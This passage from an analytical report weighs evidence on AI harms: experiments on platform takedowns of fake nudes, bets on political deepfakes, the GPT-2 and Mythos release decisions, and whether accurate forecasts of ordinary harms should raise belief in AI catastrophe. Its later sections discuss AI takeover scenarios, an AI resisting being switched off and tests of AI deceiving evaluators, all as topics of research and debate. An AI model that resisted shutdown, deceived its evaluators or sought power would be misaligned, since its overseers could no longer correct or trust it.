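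An engineer checking whether the new filters worked needs the rate of harm per user, while a charity planning how many counsellors to hire needs the total number of victims. OpenAI has published an estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, but few companies publish similar rates for image tools.

### Does a report get the picture removed?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested this in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used AI to make nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture ten times on X, from ten new accounts, for 50 posts in all. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital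 Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that gives platforms a strong legal reason to remove copied work when its owner complains.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the pictures in the nudity group in three weeks, and the researchers received no reply.

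The test has weaknesses. X removed all the copyright group's pictures of each woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. The researchers filed the copyright reports a week later than the others and had to include more information, such as a link to the original picture. A moderator can also compare two pictures more easily than she can tell whether someone consented. But that doesn't explain why X left 25 reports of sexual abuse unanswered, and the gap between the groups is too wide to be plausibly due to chance.

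Copyright is still a poor remedy, as *A Law of One's Own* (2024) argued. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself. X also sends her complaint, including her full name and street address, to the person who posted the picture.

The 48-hour rule gave privacy complaints legal force of their own. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the rule took effect in May 2026. By the deadline, all but Apple had some way to report a fake nude, and X had added an option that names the act. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. A student at Cornell Tech found that ads for paid removal services could push the official forms down in search results.

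Indicator tested whether platforms had the forms, not whether they acted on requests. Nobody appears to have published a test of removal times since the rule began. Repeating the Michigan experiment would be awkward because a request now requires a good-faith statement, and nobody could truthfully sign one for an invented woman or a volunteer who had agreed to the posting. The FTC could find out removal times more easily by demanding platforms' records.

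### Remedy or paperwork

The Michigan result is the best evidence that routine handling can work. It suggests that X could remove pictures within a day and did so when it had a legal reason to. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, quotes the lead author, Qiwei Li: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Victims can now cite a deadline instead of pleading with a website. Standing procedures also produce data. The British figures on suspected fakes exist because someone added a question to a form, and complaints to the FTC could show which platforms ignore requests.

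Li also writes that the law leaves victims to search for the pictures, document them, file the requests and keep watch, then start again when a picture appears on another site. A platform could meet every deadline even as victims had more of this work to do.

The 48-hour deadline for removal is also late by the standards of social media. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, and the 48 hours start only when the victim files a request. Removal still matters because it can stop a future employer from finding the picture.

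A form on a large platform also does little about pictures on obscure forums or in private groups. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators said an essential supplier had cut it off.

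To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the researchers used sections for other kinds of pornography on the same websites. They combined these sections so that their activity before the vote closely matched activity in the section for fakes, then compared the two afterwards. On one large forum, the section for fakes received an average of 737 more posts a week than expected. On the anonymous message board 4chan, a section for sexual requests received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that section, 86 per cent began with a request for an AI-made sexual image of a real person. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

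Some users probably moved from MrDeepfakes, but that can hardly explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 in about seven years), much less than the rise on the first forum alone.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro overstate their evidence when they write that the act caused increases. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised the number of fakes relative to other pornography even without a new law. In addition, the rise on the first forum started in March, before the vote. On the third website, posts labelled "AI-generated" increased, but those labelled "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly. The study is better evidence that the threat of prosecution produced no visible fall in fakes on these sites. It provides no evidence about the takedown duty, which began eight months after the data end.

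Deterrence also depends on whom the government pursues. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects enforcement to be politically uneven, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. The FTC's first cases will test that prediction.

Three kinds of evidence would do most to settle the argument. Platforms' records would show how long removals take and how often the same picture returns. Repeated surveys would show whether fewer teenagers become targets and how many victims know that the form exists. Researchers could also extend the forum study past May 2026 to compare sites that honour requests with sites that ignore them. If removals are fast but the share of teenagers who become targets keeps rising, the procedure is helping victims without controlling the harm. A fall in that share would be a better sign, especially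 if it were larger in places with strict rules than in similar places without them. The number of complaints can't settle the matter, because it would rise if abuse grew or if more victims learned where to complain.

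## Were the forecasters credited, or did the standards shift?

People who warned about political deepfakes can cite the AI advertisements of 2026, and people who dismissed the warnings can cite the quiet elections of 2018, 2020 and 2024. Few people on either side wrote down in advance what would prove them wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, did so in June 2018, when they bet each other a cocktail.

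### A bet with fixed terms

Crootof bet that by the end of 2018 a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, and Hwang bet that none would. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), which reproduces a story from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that other researchers also took sides. The "yes" camp would win Manhattans and the "no" camp would win tropical tiki drinks.

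No such video appeared, so the "no" camp won. That December, Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, noted that the technology had been absent from the midterms and predicted that it would not make a significant appearance in 2020 either. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* also found no credible evidence of an effect.

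The bet's terms left out many of the harms deepfakes could cause. Two months before the bet, somebody had put Indian journalist Rana Ayyub's face into a pornographic video. Chesney, Citron and Farid (2020) write in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* that it reached more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours. Nobody could have measured that, but even 1 per cent of that number would be several million phones. Strangers sent Ayyub death and rape threats and published her address, and she stopped writing for months. A second video like it would not have won Crootof the bet, because Ayyub was not a candidate.

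Fixed terms also guard against remembering a forecast too generously. The slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi, which drew more than 3 million views in 2019 according to Valley News, was not a deepfake and came out nearly five months after the bet's deadline. Many people also saw it only after the *Washington Post* had exposed it. Someone who remembered the bet loosely might still think that Crootof had only been a little early.

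The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) cited the wager as a sign of Hwang's long-standing doubts and called other sceptics "prescient", but did not mention Crootof. That is a lot of credit for one bet that covered about six months. The drinks were worth roughly the same, so anyone who put the chance of such a video below 50 per cent should have sided with Hwang, and would have won whether their estimate was 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

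Even these terms would be hard to apply today. The American Prospect (2026) describes a Republican campaign committee's deepfake of James Talarico "reading" his own old social media posts, with "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. If 2 million people had watched it without noticing the label, Crootof and Hwang would have had to decide whether the label still counted as debunking.

### "Too dangerous to release"

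OpenAI set no terms of this kind when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Jack Clark, then its policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage in which he writes that the harms AI researchers forecast will happen "at some point" if the forecasters understand the technology. But he thinks they have a poor record of predicting when the harms will come, at what scale, and how severe the effects will be.

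Clark's account of the errors fits the 2018 list of threats fairly well. Forecasters can also predict that a threat will arrive later than it does. The Outline reported that after Motherboard's first article on deepfakes, an expert estimated that an easy-to-use version of the software was a year or two away, and a Reddit user built one in two months. The more comforting part of Clark's claim is harder to accept, because forecasts that something will happen "at some point" have no date, and forecasters deserve no credit for the fact that they have not failed yet.

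Clark concluded that if forecasters cannot say when a harm will occur or how severe it will be, governments should prefer a few measures that would be useful in any future. His main example was systematic monitoring of what AI can do and how it affects society, which OpenAI had recommended in the GPT-2 announcement. He had come to doubt proposals for licences to develop AI, limits on open models and a worldwide pause. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, and he guaranteed that people would not be able to take back powers they gave to governments.

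That guarantee was too strong, since within about a year the US government had disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Clark also had a stake in the question, because a licensing system would bind his own company. But his advice on monitoring doesn't depend on the ratchet, and it is sensible for anyone who doubts their own predicted dates. By March 2025 he had become more confident about one date, writing in *Import AI 405* that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term (Clark, 2025). He still worried about backing policies that made sense only if he was right.

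Most people remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that was the newspapers' shortened version. The company wrote that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications" and called this an experiment. AI researchers soon made fun of the stronger phrase. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Shibuya (2022), in *GPT-2*, uses "Too Dangerous To Release" as a title and quotes OpenAI's milder sentence a few lines below it. The mockery depends on the stronger phrase, because a company that releases a model without incident looks foolish if it had called the model too dangerous, but not if it had said it was unsure and wanted to wait nine months.

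The old story came up again in 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held the model back for four months for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, let a few partners use it to strengthen their computer defences, and opened it to the public in June once its safeguards were ready. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed ways in which Anthropic behaved like any other company racing to build superintelligence. Anthropic's critics suspected that safety was a cover for commercial ambition, whereas OpenAI's critics in 2019 had suspected a publicity stunt.

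GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether the forecasters were right. OpenAI feared misuse that nobody had yet seen, and students copied its model within months. Anthropic, by contrast, named a specific danger, hacking, and a condition for ending the restriction. Amodei says that many companies used the delay to prepare, which is plausible, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Then in November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models. The headline on the page included the phrase "too powerful to ever release", a much bolder claim than OpenAI made in 2019. It is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside the company.

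### Which claim moved?

A reader can tell whether someone has shifted their standards by comparing their first claim, their later claim and what happened in between. If the later claim is compatible with events that would have disproved the first, the person has moved to a safer claim. It then matters whether they admitted the change, because a good forecaster should change their mind in public.

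The test applies to both sides of the argument about political deepfakes. The sceptics below are Hwang, Kapoor and Narayanan. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave warnings, as did Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher whose change of view The Daily Beast describes.

| Who | First claim | Later claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 2018: deepfakes may never be a significant threat | 2020: detectors and platforms will contain them | Almost none of consequence in 2020; common in campaign ads by 2026 |
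| Kapoor and Narayanan | 2023: cheap AI text will bring no tidal wave of misinformation | 2024: political misinformation is not an AI problem | Few AI fakes became well known in 2024 |
| Chesney and Citron | 2018: a well-timed fake could sway an election | 2020: fakes already hurt women and help liars | No election is known to have turned on one |
| Osborne | 2023: "AI minimizers" are denying the risk | 2024: AI is a snowball in an ocean of misinformation | Several large elections passed without major disruption |

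Hwang was right about the dates he named, but his reasoning has held up less well. According to Chesney and colleagues, he argued that detectors would improve as people made more deepfakes for them to learn from. However, Schneier (2025) cites research showing that good fakes now contain the faint colour changes of a heartbeat, which some detectors had relied on to identify real people. Hwang's predictions were also broad enough to fit most outcomes. He told Inverse that deepfakes would "become a factor but maybe not in the way we envision", and he said elsewhere that they may never matter much.

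Kapoor and Narayanan hardly changed their position. They had already argued in 2023 that spreading misinformation is harder than making it, and "not an AI problem" follows from that. But the slogan is harder to refute than the forecast of a tidal wave was. People could see a tidal wave, but the slogan's defenders can respond to any number of AI fakes by saying that voters wanted the lies anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan would need to say what evidence would persuade them that AI had made the difference.

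The standard changes more clearly in *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a Cardiff University blog post that calls the worry about political deepfakes "a damp squib". The post dismisses the fake Zelensky video of 2022 as too crude to be a serious attempt at misinformation. Crootof and Hwang's bet had no condition about seriousness, and it is easy to add one after seeing a bad fake. The post also says that sexual deepfakes aren't convincing anyone that the actresses were really filmed. By that standard, deception is the only harm that counts, as it was in the 2018 list of threats.

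The 2018 draft of Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* warned that a fake could sway an election if it came out too late for anyone to debunk it. By May 2020 no such thing had happened, and Chesney, Citron and Hany Farid were writing mainly about abused women and about politicians who dismiss real recordings as fake. Both of those harms were already in the 2018 draft, so Chesney and Citron had changed their emphasis rather than invented a fallback. The bigger weakness is that the draft said only that a fake "could" sway an election.

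Their evidence on distrust also warrants caution. They cite Donald Trump's 2017 suggestion that the *Access Hollywood* recording of him boasting about groping women was not genuine. Most people had not yet heard of deepfakes, so the case shows that politicians will try such a denial, but not that deepfakes made it easier.

Of the four, Osborne changed his claim the most, from a warning to something close to the sceptics' view, but he admitted the change, so he is the least guilty by the test.

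Forecasts are hard to grade when they predict both that people will believe fakes and that they will doubt what is real. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, predicted that in 2019 deepfakes would be weaponised and people would be able to call almost anything fake. Within days of the new year, opponents of Gabon's president had dismissed a video of him as a deepfake, and soldiers had attempted a coup. Nobody has shown that the video was fake. Nesta could count this as a success, but a reader who expected many convincing forgeries would not.

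In *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (2026), a blogger checked his own 2019 post in the way the test requires. The post had named both problems, and he concluded that the dismissal of real footage had turned out to be "far bigger". He doesn't measure either problem, but he does acknowledge that he missed how cheap AI tools would become and how criminals would use cloned voices to rob families.

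The prediction that trust will erode is vaguer than the prediction that a fake will decide an election, but researchers could test it. They could repeat the 2020 experiment in which Barari, Lucas and Munger showed people genuine footage of Barack Obama. If far fewer people believed such footage now, the forecasters would have evidence to cite.

### Why the past looks obvious

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance on average, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. When he told other groups that a different outcome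 had occurred, they gave that outcome a higher chance instead. Only one of the outcomes could have happened, so the passage alone does not explain the higher estimates. In a later experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still could not set it aside.

Hindsight bias can take credit away from a forecaster who was right. After the Grok scandal, it seems obvious that people would use image software to undress women they know, so an early warning reads like common sense. In other cases, it gives sceptics too much credit. In the summer of 2024, with several elections safely over, doubts about deepfakes looked like foresight, but they look less impressive after the AI advertising of the 2026 campaign. The best protection is a record from the time, such as the 2018 wager, which shows that informed people disagreed enough to bet.

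### Warnings that work

A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, which makes the person who gave it look wrong. Paul Barrett of New York University suggested that this had happened with deepfakes in the 2020 election. That explanation would also defend his own forecast, since he had named deepfakes as a threat to the election a year earlier.

*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) argues that alarm about deepfakes created four conditions that kept malicious ones out of the race: more active social media companies, new laws, greater public awareness and the difficulty of getting the technology. Warnings had little to do with that difficulty, and it was not much of an obstacle for a large party. In February 2020, India's governing party circulated deepfakes in which one of its politicians, Manoj Tiwari, appeared to address voters in a language he had not used in the original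 recording.

Farid gave a simpler explanation to NPR that October. He compared a deepfake to a bazooka and ordinary video editing to a slingshot, and said that "it turns out the slingshot works". If he is right, propagandists avoided deepfakes because they didn't need them, and would have avoided them even without any warnings.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a prevented harm from a false alarm. Prevention usually leaves evidence of failed attempts, so platforms should have records of convincing political deepfakes that they removed before many people saw them. If they removed almost none, either nobody intended to use deepfakes or the warnings deterred those who did. Leaked plans or court evidence from propaganda agencies could distinguish these explanations by showing whether anyone considered a deepfake and why they dropped the idea.

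Comparing places would also help. The millennium bug was a fault that programmers feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000. Afterwards, critics of the alarm pointed to countries such as Italy that had spent little on repairs and had few failures. That suggested some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired. For deepfakes, researchers could compare elections with similar technology but different levels of preparation.

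Another test is what happens when defences weaken. The US government closed several of its bodies for countering foreign influence in 2025, and AI fakes were widespread in the next year's campaign. This is not clear support for Barrett, because most of the known fakes came openly from American campaigns, which those bodies had never policed, and the software had improved enormously since 2020. On present evidence, nobody can say how much effect the warnings had. Forecasters could make the question easier to answer by stating in advance what they would expect to see if people acted on their warning, and what they would expect if the danger had never existed.

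### Grading a story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, took a larger risk than most forecasters. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. It contains dozens of claims, and he expected to get many wrong.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 of them fully correct. Its yearly figures count another nine as ambiguous or partly correct and seven as wrong, but its totals row lists eight and six, which leaves two predictions unaccounted for. Accuracy was lower for later years, with seven of the nine predictions for 2022 fully correct but only seven of the 16 for 2024.

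This is an impressive record for forecasts made before most people had used a chatbot, but the grades are less reliable than they look. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who has worked with Kokotajlo on later forecasts. A careful study would use several graders who did not know whose predictions they were marking, and would compare the results with what other informed people expected in 2021.

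Kokotajlo graded his own predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that companies would stop relying mainly on bigger models and let models work longer before answering, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He predicted new chip factories too early, and he expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, though they came in 2022. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots, which he now thinks was too low.

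His worst section was about propaganda. He had predicted that AI-written propaganda and automated censorship would increase greatly from 2024, until by 2026 American liberals and conservatives used entirely separate sets of technology. "I think I basically missed this", he told Collier. Later in the interview he was less sure, and said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone having noticed. He is right that the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. But separate technologies would have been visible, and they did not appear, so that part of the forecast failed regardless of how much propaganda bots produce. To his credit, he did not claim success because of the uncertainty, and he ended by agreeing that he was probably wrong overall.

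Admirers have been more generous. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo that "he got it all right", then retracts this in the next line and lists exceptions, including propaganda. Readers are likely to remember the initial praise. Kokotajlo was best at predicting what engineers would build and worst at predicting what political groups would do with it, roughly the division Clark described.

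### Who gets named

Some of the credit was official. Both Citron and Clark testified at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. A doubter, Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also submitted a statement (Westling 2019, in *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*), which starts from the point that deception is nothing new. Congress therefore heard from some of the early authors within about a year of their warnings, six years before it passed a law. Lawyers still remember Chesney and Citron. The Federalist Society's *Deep Dive Episode 168* calls their 2018 articles "groundbreaking", although in a speaker's biography, where praise is customary.

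The Take It Down Act names none of the forecasters. This is weak evidence about their influence, because statutes normally consist of definitions, duties and penalties. When officials defend such a law, victims are more useful to them than forecasters. Minnesota's lawyers, for example, relied on victims' testimony to defend the state's ban on nudification tools.

In a negligence lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, so an old warning is valuable evidence. A family suing over a chatbot could cite Weizenbaum on how easily people become attached to a program, or DeepMind's 2021 catalogue on bad advice about suicide. The company would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have known. Specific warnings are more useful to a court than vague ones.

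Lawmakers may also accept a warning but reject the advice that comes with it. Citron is vice-president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate image abuse. The group welcomed the act's criminal ban, but Congress also passed a takedown rule that the group would not support because it thought people could misuse the rule against lawful speech.

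## Should correct forecasts of ordinary harms raise belief in catastrophe?

Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw much of the AI technology of the 2020s, and he now warns that AI may escape human control. Someone impressed by his earlier forecasts might be inclined to believe this warning too. But many people who warned early about ordinary harms, including Chesney and Citron, are known for work on other subjects, not for predicting catastrophe. Their success is evidence about Kokotajlo's warning only if both kinds of forecast depend on the same insight.

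### Three readings of the record

People who think the record supports warnings of catastrophe usually point to how the forecasters reasoned. The forecasters considered what a technology could do and who would want to use it, without waiting for a victim. Brundage and colleagues, for example, expected AI-assisted cyberattacks before anyone had documented one. Warnings of catastrophe rest on similar reasoning. If companies build systems that outperform people at most tasks and cannot reliably control what those systems aim at, people may lose control of them. People who hold this view don't count the lack of precedent as an objection, because every harm in the record was once unprecedented.

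*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, makes a related argument using an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a global disaster. "Base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that simple models often fail. The growthers were right. The paper acknowledges that other scares proved unfounded, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

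That is a reasonable request, but the comparison with Covid is imperfect. The early cases in Wuhan were the same harm as the pandemic on a smaller scale, so the growthers were extrapolating the harm they feared. AI's abilities have grown quickly, but somebody still has to argue that ability leads to catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes of 2024, are the best-known critics of such forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society and remained under human control. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment is slow because organisations have to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they add that widely predicted harms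 such as the manipulation of elections had not happened.

This gives sceptics a good argument for thinking catastrophe less likely. A forecast of catastrophe is mainly a claim about how severe the harm will be and how society will respond. Kokotajlo's 2021 story and Jack Clark's look back at GPT-2 suggest that forecasters have been much better at predicting AI's capabilities than either of these. If someone correctly predicts ten harms but expects each to be far worse than it is, people should discount her next prediction of severity.

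However, the same guide says that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Unpredictable effects can be worse than expected as well as milder. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and conclude that institutions must be ready to react to harms nobody foresaw.

They also limit their argument about slow deployment to jobs and the economy. An attacker, they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. Their optimism about misuse rests on defence. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get. A series of quiet elections therefore gives little reassurance about the risk of an attack on a power grid.

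Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply called *AI is not normal technology* describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. In May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI was still well behind professional forecasters. That summer a team of the ten best bots tied statistically with ten professionals, as Ben Wilson reported in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026). The bots did not outperform the professionals, so the prediction about forecasting has survived, but only just. In Hackenburg's experiments AI was far better than professional canvassers at raising donations, though giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests. The forecasters and the sceptics have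 thus each had most trouble with one kind of claim. The forecasters tended to overestimate effects on society, and the sceptics may have underestimated what AI can do.

A third view is that correct forecasts of ordinary harms are weak evidence about catastrophe either way, because the two have different causes. A fake nude requires a person who wants one and a tool that does what he asks. In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, the tool does something its makers never wanted. A very capable system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so, because power helps with almost any goal. Forecasters had to understand image software and human spite to foresee fake nudes, but they would have to know what goals future systems will have, and whether people will be able to stop them, to foresee the paperclip disaster.

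Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view too. In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill with elections does not carry over to aliens. By the same reasoning, her mistakes about elections should not count against her forecast about aliens. Sceptics who say that the record on ordinary harms is irrelevant to catastrophe therefore cannot cite its failures as evidence against catastrophe.

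The argument about causes is strongest for a takeover by AI and weaker for catastrophic misuse. Warnings about sexual deepfakes are not relevant to whether an AI system would resist being switched off. But a criminal who uses AI to hack a hospital needs many of the same abilities as an army that uses it to shut down a country's electricity, so the early warnings about automated hacking are relevant to the danger of a very large cyberattack.

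Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better evidence for that question. They call the paperclip disaster a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Astronomers likewise gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they were unsure of its path, and further measurements resolved the doubt. The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor take other unmeasured dangers seriously, such as the erosion of social trust. The objection is fair, but their advice is still good, because tests of whether AI systems deceive their evaluators are better evidence about loss of control than any count of forecasters' past successes.

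### How far a good record can move an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief using new evidence. The new odds that the belief is true are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a forecaster is either discerning, in which case 70 per cent of her warnings come true, or alarmist, in which case 40 per cent do. At first the two are equally likely. She then gives four warnings, and three come true. The probability of that record, with the hits and the miss in a particular order, is:

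- if she is discerning: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.103
- if she is alarmist: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.038

The record is about 2.7 times as likely if she is discerning as if she is not, so the odds that she is discerning rise from even to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent.

Now she warns of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent when a discerning forecaster gives such a warning and 1 per cent when an alarmist does. Before anyone checked her record, the estimate would have been halfway between the two, at 3 per cent. Her good record raises it by less than one percentage point, to 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 1, or 3.9 per cent.

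The next table changes one or more of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| A longer record: 30 hits and 10 misses | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| The three hits came from one insight, so they count as one | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Two of the hits count as misses because she exaggerated their severity | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| The risk is 3% whichever kind of forecaster warns | 3.0% | 3.0% |
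| The risk is 50% when a discerning forecaster warns | 25.5% | 36.7% |
| She has only a 10% chance of being discerning at first, and the risk is 50% if she is and 0.1% if not | 5.1% | 11.5% |

A longer record of correct forecasts can't raise the estimated risk of catastrophe above 5 per cent, because that is the risk assumed when a forecaster known to be discerning warns of one. The record can change the estimate substantially only if a discerning forecaster's warning of catastrophe is assumed to be much more reliable than an alarmist's. Supporters of the forecasters believe something like this. People who think that catastrophe has different causes from ordinary harms believe that the two warnings are equally reliable, in which case no record would change the estimate. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, because the difference in reliability is one of its inputs.

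The estimate also depends on how people count correct forecasts. Fake videos, cloned voices and machine-written propaganda could all follow from one correct insight, that software which imitates human work would keep improving. Someone who had that insight and was wrong about one other thing would have one correct forecast and one wrong one, which would lower the estimate slightly. Counting by severity changes the estimate more and leads to the sceptics' conclusion.

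The real scores for the 2018 list of threats are six hits, one miss and three partial successes. With the numbers from the original example, these scores would raise the estimate to 4.7 per cent if the partial successes are ignored and to 3.6 per cent if they are counted as misses. Both figures assume that the ten threats are independent, which they are not.

### Extrapolating from small harms

Another approach is to look at the harms themselves rather than the forecasters. In many fields, disasters become less frequent in a regular way as their size increases. If AI harms followed such a pattern, researchers could estimate how often a huge one would occur by counting the small ones.

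Suppose, again purely for illustration, that ten AI-related events a year kill at least one person, and that the frequency falls as a power of size:

events per year that kill at least *x* people = 10 ÷ *x*ᵃ

The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier. If it is 1, events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent, and an event that kills at least a million people happens once in 100,000 years. If it is 0.5, events ten times as deadly are about a third as frequent, and one that kills at least a million happens once in 100 years. The small events are equally common in both cases, but the large one is a thousand times as frequent when *a* is 0.5.

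To choose between the exponents, researchers might count how many of the first ten events killed ten or more people. They would expect one such event on average if the exponent is 1 and about three if it is 0.5. But the chance of finding exactly two is about 19 per cent with an exponent of 1 and 22 per cent with 0.5, so if they found two, a year of counting would barely help them choose.

More data would help, but slowly. After ten years and 100 events, they might estimate the exponent at 0.75, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 0.9. They would then expect an event that kills a million people once every 400 to 25,000 years. The range is so wide because a million is six factors of ten, and an error in the exponent compounds with each factor. An error of 0.1 changes the answer about fourfold.

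Narayanan and Kapoor point out that astronomers use this kind of extrapolation successfully for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between an asteroid's size and how often one strikes is physical, so new laws and products do not change it. By contrast, nobody has a reliable count of deaths caused by AI, and the technology changes so quickly that a count from 2026 might not apply in 2030.

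The method fails completely if catastrophes have a different cause from ordinary harms. The deaths linked to chatbots happened one or two at a time after private conversations. If ten times as many people used chatbots, there might be ten times as many of these deaths, but still no single event that killed a million people. Suppose researchers somehow established that the exponent was exactly 1, so that ordinary AI accidents would kill a million people once in 100,000 years. If a separate danger that left no trace in their data, such as an AI takeover, had a probability of one in 1,000 each year, the true risk would be about a hundred times as high as they had calculated.

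Some researchers instead estimate the risk by comparing AI with other kinds of event. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used different comparisons to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and he considers them a non-speculative reason for concern. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such comparisons, including those with the Industrial Revolution and animal extinctions, because none of them shows whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The wide range supports their doubts about the numbers, since the choice of comparison changes the estimate more than 1,600-fold, but it does not support treating the risk as zero.

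### What a forecasting tournament found

Researchers can also ask directly whether good forecasters of ordinary events give higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

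The participants answered 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores in the near future to human extinction by 2100. They explained their reasons and spent four months trying to persuade one another. Because the organisers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction, they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what the other participants would say.

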